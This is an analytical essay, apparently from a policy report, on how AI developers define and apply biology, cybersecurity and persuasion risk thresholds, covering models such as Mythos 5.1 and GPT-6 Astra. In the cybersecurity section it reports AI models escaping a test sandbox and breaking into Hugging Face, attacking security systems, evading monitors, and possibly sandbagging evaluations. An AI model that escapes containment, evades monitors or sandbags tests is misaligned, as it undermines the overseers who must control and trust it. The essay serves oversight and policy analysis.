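In expert red-teaming, specialists try to use a model for a harmful project and report how much it helped. Anthropic asked the specialists to rate this uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the three chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. No expert had yet given any model a 4.

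One of the three chemists on the panel found no useful help at all, so the measurement isn't very stable. The top score is also hard to award, because a world leader may already have thought of a rare insight and anyone else may not recognise it as rare. The absence of 4s is still evidence that the models were not supplying striking new ideas, especially as both experts and non-specialists complained that Mythos 5.1 kept converging on the same design.

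The planning exercise, run with the firm Frontier Design Group, used the defensive problem of protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates each worked for 16 hours with someone skilled in using language models. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and had the highest score for innovation. Anthropic and the firm concluded that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario. Specialists kept a modest advantage because they noticed technical details that the model missed.

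This result points most strongly towards the threshold because it bears directly on whether a team with the model still needs a specialist. Its two large weaknesses are that only five teams took part and that similar scores could mean either that the plans were equally good or that the graders could not see the difference. The specialists were also not necessarily among the few hundred people Anthropic has in mind. Because every team had the model, the exercise could not show how much the model contributed, although seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without it.

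The design tasks have clearer scores. In one, from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model gets a set of RNA sequences with measurements of an unnamed property. It has to predict the measurements for other sequences and design new sequences that score highly on that property. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people at the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 beat three quarters of them on design and nine tenths on prediction, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat the best person's result.

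In a second task, the model had to predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble. Using reasoning alone, it outperformed a standard application of a specialised protein model, but this task has no human baseline. Anthropic regards both tasks as "necessary but insufficient" early indicators. The tasks last hours and test a skill that many biology projects need, whereas the threshold concerns a whole project.

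Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because of four weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It had poor strategic judgment, accepting whatever framing a user gave it and playing down obstacles until someone challenged it. It sometimes misrepresented published findings. It also gave estimates without stating their uncertainty and made plans that ignored limits on space and staff. Anthropic was modestly less confident in this conclusion because the red team had used a version trained without refusals, and it suspected these weaknesses were more pronounced in that version.

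*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence on chemical and biological (CB) risk, agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold. But it notes that this conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of it. It also estimates that people had two to ten times the model's resources on the RNA task, so the model's score may be too low. This last criticism matters less than the others, because Anthropic already considers the task insufficient and a higher score would probably not have changed the decision.

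### The judgments of November 2026

On 9 November Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed the upper threshold.

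*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. Teams again had 16 hours, this time for one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants across the two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in the time without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

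Fifteen eight-hour working days is about 7.5 times the 16 hours the teams had. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy listed substantial acceleration as an example of what would count, so under that version this estimate would have been fairly direct evidence, at least for the planning stage. Under the current wording, acceleration counts only if the time saved replaces a leading specialist. The low feasibility scores are evidence against that, though they may partly reflect how little anyone can plan in 16 hours.

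Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and thinks such an incremental improvement is unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold. But he doubts the method, because Anthropic has not specified what higher number would have changed its mind, and he is not convinced that the same exercises would catch a sudden advance beforehand. This seems right, since if someone finds a way to work around the models' usual faults, the old results will be weak evidence of what the same models can then do.

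OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High in biology and chemistry, which is below Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found small net progress on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the models deserve the higher rating but is "not so confident that they don't", partly because they may have sandbagged, meaning deliberately done badly on a test. Sandbagging is a particular problem for these thresholds because the evidence that a model is below them consists largely of tasks it failed.

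The system card also describes several newer biology tests, which Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes:

- Bio-Probe has the model predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench has it develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, with separate grades for accuracy and novelty.
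- A test by Sequitur Research has it carry out laboratory work in simulation, on harmless organisms.

Bio-Probe partly makes up for the lack of an answer key, because the results exist but the model cannot have read them. The simulated laboratory comes closest to testing the second route to Critical, in which no people are involved. OpenAI calls all three tests exploratory, and success in a simulation doesn't show that a model could handle most of the problems that arise with real equipment.

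Unlike Mythos 5.1, GPT-6.2 Astra had a published outside assessment of its biological capabilities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests on several versions, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change. This supports OpenAI's decision to leave the rating unchanged, but a comparison with earlier models can't establish how far any of these models is from Critical.

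### A model that invents nothing

A model might make an average specialist as productive as a leading one without ever producing original ideas. Whether it crosses the threshold depends first on what "productive" means. If the specialist only does routine work faster, the case for crossing is weak under the current thresholds, though version 2.1 might have covered it. The question is harder if the specialist can now complete projects that only leading specialists could complete before.

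Under OpenAI's first route, this model would reach Critical if those projects included developing a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires the threat to be new, but the expert could supply the new idea and the model everything else. Anthropic's current wording gives the same result, because the model has functionally substituted for a leader if a team of ordinary specialists no longer needs to recruit one.

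Anthropic's assessments are less clear on this point because they count weakness at generating original ideas as evidence that a model has not crossed the threshold. That is reasonable if leading specialists are scarce because few people have such ideas. But if they are scarce because few people have enough experience, such as knowing which approach will fail and how to rescue an experiment, a model could replace most of what a leading specialist contributes and still score badly for novelty.

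The scarcity of expertise is one reason to count such a model. Suppose that 300 people in the field could lead a project of this kind and 30,000 others could not. A model that enabled the others to lead one, even without contributing any new ideas, would increase the number of capable people about a hundredfold.

Anthropic's two main human tests would probably give conflicting results for such a model. Red-teamers would keep scoring it 2 or 3, since a 4 requires rare insight, while in the planning exercises teams without a specialist would do as well as teams with one. The results for Mythos 5.1 already look somewhat like this, although its poor judgment and unreliable estimates are good reasons to think it was not yet such a model.

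## Cybersecurity thresholds and the absence of human direction

OpenAI and Anthropic define their biology thresholds mostly by what a person could do with a model's help, but OpenAI's top cybersecurity threshold depends on what a model can do without human direction. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical in any category. The company released it two days after announcing the rating.

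### What the thresholds require

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's two examples are "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" and "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A hardened target is a system with extra protections against attack.

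A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is to "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and to do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

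The High threshold covers a larger volume of familiar attacks, while the Critical threshold covers new ones. OpenAI considers new attacks the most serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce". If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security.

Neither threshold is defined by comparison with a reference person, but the Critical threshold describes elite human work. Before 2026, most people who could break into a fully updated browser or operating system through flaws they had found themselves worked in government hacking units or a few specialist research teams. Even those teams tended to concentrate on a few products, so the word "many" in the Critical threshold probably sets it above what any one of them could do.

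It makes sense to define the threshold without referring to a user. If a model needs only a goal, a beginner could use it to launch the same attack as an intelligence agency. The threshold also covers attacks that nobody asked for, which a threshold based on novice or expert uplift would miss.

A threshold that requires the absence of human direction could miss a model that makes skilled attackers far more dangerous but still needs their guidance. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, made this criticism of the High threshold and called the Critical threshold "extremely high". OpenAI partly answered the criticism in December 2025, when it explained that High includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. But it also counted zero-day exploits against well-defended systems as High, so the first route to Critical differs from High mainly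 in how many systems the model can break into, how severe the flaws are and how little people help.

### Other developers' thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the thresholds that member companies had in January 2026. Some of these thresholds have a reference person.

| Threshold | Person in the wording | What the model does |
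|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: cyber uplift level 1 | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic: Cyber Operations | None | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Amazon | A moderately skilled actor, such as someone with an undergraduate's grasp of offensive security | Enables the person to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
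| Microsoft: Critical | A low-skilled actor, or a well-resourced expert | Helps the first exploit major flaws, or the second carry out novel strategies against hardened targets |
| Meta: Cyber 2 | Defenders | Finds and exploits critical zero-day flaws before defenders can find and fix them |

Microsoft's threshold covers skilled attackers, whom OpenAI's Critical threshold leaves out. Meta compares the model with the people trying to stop it. This is arguably the most relevant comparison, since a flaw is much less useful once the software's maker has fixed it. The Forum found no consensus among its members on what counts as "significant" help or as state-of-the-art security.

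Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Google can still release a model that reaches the cyber threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, based partly on what rival models already offer. The framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. A separate threshold for stealth and situational awareness covers the risk of a model undermining human control during internal use. According to Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model passed an early-warning level for cyber but did not reach the threshold.

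Anthropic has restricted models because of their cyber abilities without relying on a threshold. It decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available and used it in a defensive security programme with a few partners. According to *Overview*, a summary of that model's system card, Anthropic made this decision because of the model's cyber capabilities, "not … RSP requirements". The company later released Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners and released the same model to everyone else as Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk cyber tasks.

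### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test. They used a zero-day flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the two was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable unreleased system.

On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that several critics thought the models had met the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had done so, and asked whether OpenAI would have Critical-level safeguards before continuing. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the threshold supported this, because the system had worked by itself over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits.

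Johnson also identified the best counterargument. The first route requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. A stricter reader might want to see a model take control of the core of an operating system. One incident is also weak evidence about "many" systems.

The second route fits the incident better. The models had no instruction to attack Hugging Face, so they had even less direction than the wording allows. It is less clear whether their strategy was novel or the systems they broke into were hardened. OpenAI could have argued either point, but it did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and promised a technical report after its review. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works. That seems fair, because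 outsiders cannot check a classification without knowing which condition the model failed to meet.

A related dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. Critics claimed that OpenAI had not applied the required safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also act independently for long periods. The framework mentions such autonomy when it describes the risk, but does not make it a condition of the safeguards it lists for large-scale internal use. Johnson argued that, in any case, OpenAI could no longer use this defence after the Hugging Face incident.

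### From 7 August to release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI said that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It did not explain why the incident left the High rating unchanged. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

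On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many other tasks involving Astra. Monitoring the models' reasoning and actions now added roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to stop the activity.

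It is hard to tell how much of this the Critical threshold caused. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI also said it had paused some work immediately after the incident, and on 1 September it described the two-week pause as following the incident. The threshold accounts for at least one change, since the 7 August finding led OpenAI to monitor all use of Astra with tools.

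OpenAI never stopped development completely. It continued smaller-scale training, and on 28 August it restarted a large run it had held back. Four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's promise to halt development applies only once a model has reached Critical, and only until OpenAI has specified suitable standards. Because it announced both together, OpenAI could keep to the wording of the promise without a full halt, if its account of the safeguards counts as a specified standard. That account describes what the safeguards must achieve, such as preventing attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, but sets no measurable pass mark.

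OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra but reserved its most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. It planned to extend these to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at launch, ordinary users could do defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws but could not create exploits.

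### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI used automated tests, its own experts and an outside security company, Irregular. The following results come from Astra's system card and OpenAI's launch figures reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in a browser component | 100% | 78.5% |
| Fresh version: 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |
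| Sandbox Bench: 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses internally | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber: 226 challenges in real software and hardware | 86 solved | 34 solved |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark gives the model a description of each flaw and its fix, then tests whether the model can turn the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

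OpenAI built the fresh version to avoid this problem, using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The fall from 100% to 39% probably overstates the effect of contamination, because the original test gives partial credit and combines five attempts, while OpenAI describes the fresh results by how often the model gained full control of the program. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Astra scored more than three times as high, and it also found and used two zero-day flaws, which the test did not require.

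The expert-led assessments are the most relevant to the threshold. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra compromised a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

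Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra's successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest category.

### Many, hardened and of all severity levels

OpenAI did not specify which of the two routes Astra had met. Its plain-language summary loosely follows the first, describing a model that can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is a lower bar than "without human intervention", since a person could guide some of the steps. The summary also leaves out severity.

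The evidence for autonomy is strong under either wording. The only clear human contribution to the browser attack was noticing that the first version lacked protections, and Astra did the rest alone. Full control of an operating system is the kind of severe result that Johnson had suggested a strict reader might require.

Applying the terms "many" and "hardened" took more judgement. In its expert-led tests, OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system. Irregular's work adds more products, but under its definition none was fully hardened. "Critical systems" is also open to interpretation. The disasters OpenAI wants to prevent include the disruption of industrial controls and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into financial systems, but the successes it described mostly involved general-purpose software. Many critical systems run such software, so the inference from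 one to the other is reasonable, but someone determined to keep Astra at High could have found grounds to do so.

OpenAI resolved these doubts cautiously for Astra. In July, the same vague wording had allowed it not to classify two other models as Critical after a real attack. The cases differ, since controlled tests show more clearly than a real attack what a model can do alone, but in both the wording left the result to OpenAI's judgement.

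### Releasing a model at the top threshold

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to sell a model with Critical capabilities once its safeguards are sufficient, although Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, so the company that wants to sell the model also judges whether it is safe enough.

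OpenAI argues that it can release Astra because the public does not get the capability it measured. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved creating a trial exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Without outer filters, it refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get round its training, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms tested the full set of safeguards and found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI also argues that defenders need such models to find and fix flaws before attackers do.

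To assess the danger from the model itself, OpenAI relied partly on a test based on the Hugging Face incident. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also believes the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the incident, which happened in an internal test.

The doubts concern how much assurance this provides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. OpenAI's searches found new ways to make Astra help with exploits. The company addressed these, but others may remain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added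 to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

The case that safeguards would prevent misuse by ordinary customers is fairly strong, because an attacker would have to get past several layers of them repeatedly. The case is weaker for a misaligned model, where the main protections are a good record in tests and a monitor that the model can sometimes evade. Restricting customers' access does not reduce that risk during development, which is when the July attack took place.

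Critical is also the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so a much more capable successor to Astra would receive the same rating. OpenAI would again have to judge its safeguards sufficient, but no higher threshold would require stronger safeguards unless the company added one when revising the framework.

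## Persuasion thresholds and their removal from OpenAI's framework

From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI graded its models on persuasion. All the models it tested for persuasion between August 2024 and February 2025 scored Medium, the second of four levels. OpenAI then dropped the category because it judged that persuasion did not meet its criteria for the most serious risks. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 to comply with European rules. Neither company compares a model with a human persuader in its newer wording.

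### The four levels

The persuasion category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered content that changes people's beliefs or gets them to act on those beliefs. It included deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Examples of strong persuasion were a canvasser's conversation with a single voter and a highly polished podcast. OpenAI reasoned that such persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, but that a model could produce everything up to its level of skill with almost none.

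| Level | Human standard | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
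| Critical | None; the content could "convince almost anyone" to act against their "natural interest" | A superhuman threat that could help control states or extract secrets |

The first three persuasion levels compare the model with a person whose performance it matches, whereas the reference person in the biology thresholds is someone the model helps. The Critical persuasion level does not compare the model with a person, and its definition mentions only the people the model targets.

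The High level mattered most in practice, because OpenAI could not release a model that stayed at that level despite its safeguards. It was also the vaguest level, and OpenAI gave no example of the "country-wide change agent" that defined it. The phrase suggests a national leader or the head of a mass movement, but such people persuade partly through their office, fame and organisation, which no test of written arguments can measure.

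It is also unclear whether the comparison is about the effect on each listener or on the whole country. Suppose a leader speaks to 100,000 people at rallies and changes the votes of 16% of them, while a model has five million users and changes the votes of 4%. The leader is four times as persuasive per person, but the model changes 200,000 votes and the leader only 16,000.

### How OpenAI scored its models

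OpenAI's first and most direct comparison with human persuaders is in its *GPT-4o System Card* from August 2024, which describes tests of whether articles and chatbots changed participants' opinions on political topics. Overall, GPT-4o's text was no more persuasive than articles by professional writers, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. Under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance, this put the text version marginally into Medium. GPT-4o scored Low in every other category, so persuasion alone made its overall rating Medium.

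The voice version of GPT-4o scored Low. Among more than 3,800 people in US states without competitive Senate races, its audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, both effects were close to zero.

By December 2024 OpenAI was using a different method, described in its *o1 System Card* (2024). OpenAI collected persuasive human replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators then rated the replies from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 ratings. OpenAI calculated the probability that a random reply from the model had a higher rating than a random human reply, and treated this as the model's percentile among humans. Both o1 and GPT-4o scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI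 counted anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman.

That label is too strong. If a model always wrote as well as the human at the 95th percentile, one human reply in twenty would still be as good as its own or better. Evaluators judged how persuasive a reply seemed, whereas the GPT-4o study had measured whether people changed their minds. Models were also now compared with people who argue on an internet forum. A model that cannot clearly beat them probably cannot match a national leader, so the test could support a rating below High, but it could not have shown that a model had reached High.

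| Model | Rating | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Medium for text, Low for voice | Professional articles, human audio clips and conversations | Better than the articles in 3 of 12 cases; weaker than people in voice |
| o1 (December 2024) | Medium | Forum replies | 80th to 90th percentile |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | Medium | Forum replies | 80th to 90th percentile |
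| Deep research (February 2025) | Medium | Forum replies | 80th to 90th percentile |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Medium | None | Tested only against another model |

OpenAI's remaining tests involved no human persuaders. In one, people chose between political messages written by two models. Against GPT-4o, o1 won 47.1% of these comparisons according to its own system card and 53.3% according to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, so the two models were about equal.

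Two other tests were games between models. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which has $100 to spend. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without arousing suspicion. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of MakeMePay conversations, partly by asking for only two or three dollars, and won MakeMeSay 72% of the time. These were the only persuasion results behind its rating, and they may reflect how easily GPT-4o is fooled as much as how well GPT-4.5 can persuade people.

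OpenAI had stopped reporting a human comparison for its newest model before it removed the threshold. It also had doubts about the approach. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* explains that real persuasion also depends on how an actor personalises content, distributes it and presents it over time. The influence operations OpenAI had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, which a single forum reply cannot capture. OpenAI added that deep research was too slow and expensive for mass persuasion, which concerns risk more than capability.

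### The removal in April 2025

The second version of the framework introduced five criteria for what OpenAI calls a tracked category, meaning one with thresholds and required safeguards. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is:

- plausible, with an identifiable causal path to severe harm;
- measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe, by the framework's definition of severe harm;
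- net new, in that nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to prevent it from following.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criterion they failed. It also argued that many of these risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

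According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, would cover manipulation, and its usage rules would restrict political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI would continue to investigate misuse, including influence operations. It also supported technical standards and state laws for labelling the origin of content.

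OpenAI also removed nuclear weapons from the main list at this point, but made them a research category, which commits the company to further work on threats and tests. Persuasion did not become a research category, and the existing ones cover only parts of it, such as deception by a model that is trying to undermine its safeguards.

### Testing the argument

The argument for removal works only if persuasion fails at least one criterion and the other measures are good enough for whatever risk remains. The failed criterion is most likely severity, since OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm. A manipulated election does not in itself kill thousands of people or destroy hundreds of billions of dollars. But the 2023 framework had a similar definition of catastrophic harm and still included persuasion. Severity also seems easy to establish for the old Critical level, since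 anyone who could talk almost anybody into acting against their own interest could do so to people who guard weapons or control large sums of money. The same example gives a plausible causal path.

The novelty criterion also does little to justify OpenAI's removal of persuasion. It explicitly covers harms that were possible before but not at the same cost, and OpenAI originally worried about persuasion because AI could lower its cost.

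The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a better reason for removing it. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote several critics of the removal but also report the views of an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who found it reasonable. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous risk than weapons or cyberattacks. The GPT-4o study shows that OpenAI could measure short-term changes of opinion, but nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from such measurements. However, OpenAI created its research categories partly for capabilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, so the difficulty is an argument for moving persuasion there rather than dropping it.

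In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz identifies the last criterion as the only technical reason he could find for the exclusion. He accepts some of its logic, since society can often muddle through harms that it can deal with after they start. But he objects that persuasion may go uncorrected, because people who have been persuaded will not want to undo it. A model at the Critical level could presumably also convince people that it was not at that level.

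This objection is strong for the Critical threshold but much weaker for Medium. The persuasive effects of GPT-4o's voice nearly vanished within a week, and opponents respond to ordinary propaganda. Mowshowitz thinks the problem starts well below Critical. That is possible, but there is little evidence on where it starts.

The other measures, usage rules and investigations, are suited to dealing with customers who run propaganda campaigns through OpenAI's products. They take effect after release and set no capability level at which OpenAI must withhold a model. They also do little about a model that manipulates people, such as the staff who supervise it, on its own initiative. Mowshowitz adds that no response from society could cope with a model at the old Critical level.

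Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be "inching up" on them. The timing fits her worry only partly, because models were close to the 95th percentile on the forum test but nothing OpenAI published suggested they were close to the High level. On balance, OpenAI had fair reasons to stop treating everyday political persuasion as a catastrophic risk, but poor reasons for dropping the top two levels without at least making them a research category.

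### Experiments with people

Several large experiments appeared in the months after the removal. For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had 1,242 people take part in an online quiz that paid for correct answers. A persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer each quiz taker towards a right or wrong answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers followed the model's suggestion about 68% of the time and the humans' about 60%. When the suggested answer was wrong, the figures were about 46% and 35%.

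Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran short debates with 900 people for *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than when the opponent debated a human. Without that information, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over human debaters.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than personalisation or model size. The most persuasive combination shifted opinion by an estimated 16 percentage points on average,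 and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained, making it much more durable than the effect in OpenAI's own voice results. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

These results put models above the old Medium level, since the quiz compared Claude with ordinary people who had money at stake, which is a harder standard than a conversation with a random person. The results do not show that models had reached High, because the human opponents were not national leaders or even professional campaigners, and the Science study mainly compared models and methods with one another. Participants were also paid for their attention, while a real campaign would first have to get people to talk to a chatbot. But if High refers to the total effect on a country,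 a 16-point shift across the population would be enormous, and the case for High would depend mostly on how many people the models could reach.

The model remained far from the Critical threshold. The closest test was its attempts to persuade quiz takers to accept wrong answers, which lost them money. These attempts failed more than half the time, even though very little money was at stake.

### Harmful manipulation

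When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, European lawmakers were already objecting to a draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Goldman and Kahn reported that the draft made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks and calls for risk tiers. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example of how a company might comply, published by the research organisation METR, defines tiers based on model capabilities for each of the four risks.

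Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and described it as exploratory. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, released in May 2026, defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. The framework describes three tiers each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, with examples. For manipulation it has no tiers, only a paragraph stating that OpenAI's approach "remains exploratory due to its nascency" and may change substantially. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but is still developing a method for manipulation.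 As in 2025, it prefers monitoring for manipulation after release to testing for it beforehand.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | How persuasive the content is | Change in beliefs and behaviour, and the resulting harm | None specified |
| Human persuader as a standard | Yes, up to High | No | No |
| Levels | Four | One | None described |

"Nascency" is an odd reason for OpenAI to give, because it had published four levels of persuasion more than two years earlier, although the word may refer to the methods of assessment. OpenAI still uses human standards elsewhere in the same document, which compares models with expert humans in its tiers for loss of control. The document also sets a lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, counting a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it would be harder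 to argue here that manipulation is not severe enough.

Google DeepMind's wording avoids the problem of deciding who counts as a country-wide change agent. It also applies to a model that persuades in ways no human does, such as by producing dozens of factual claims in a few minutes. But someone still has to judge what counts as "substantially" and trace a change of belief to severe harm, which is the step that made persuasion hard to measure in the first place. OpenAI's 2026 text is even less specific. The company promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it describes no capability that would show when a model's risk of manipulation had reached that point.

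## Expert working time as a unit of capability

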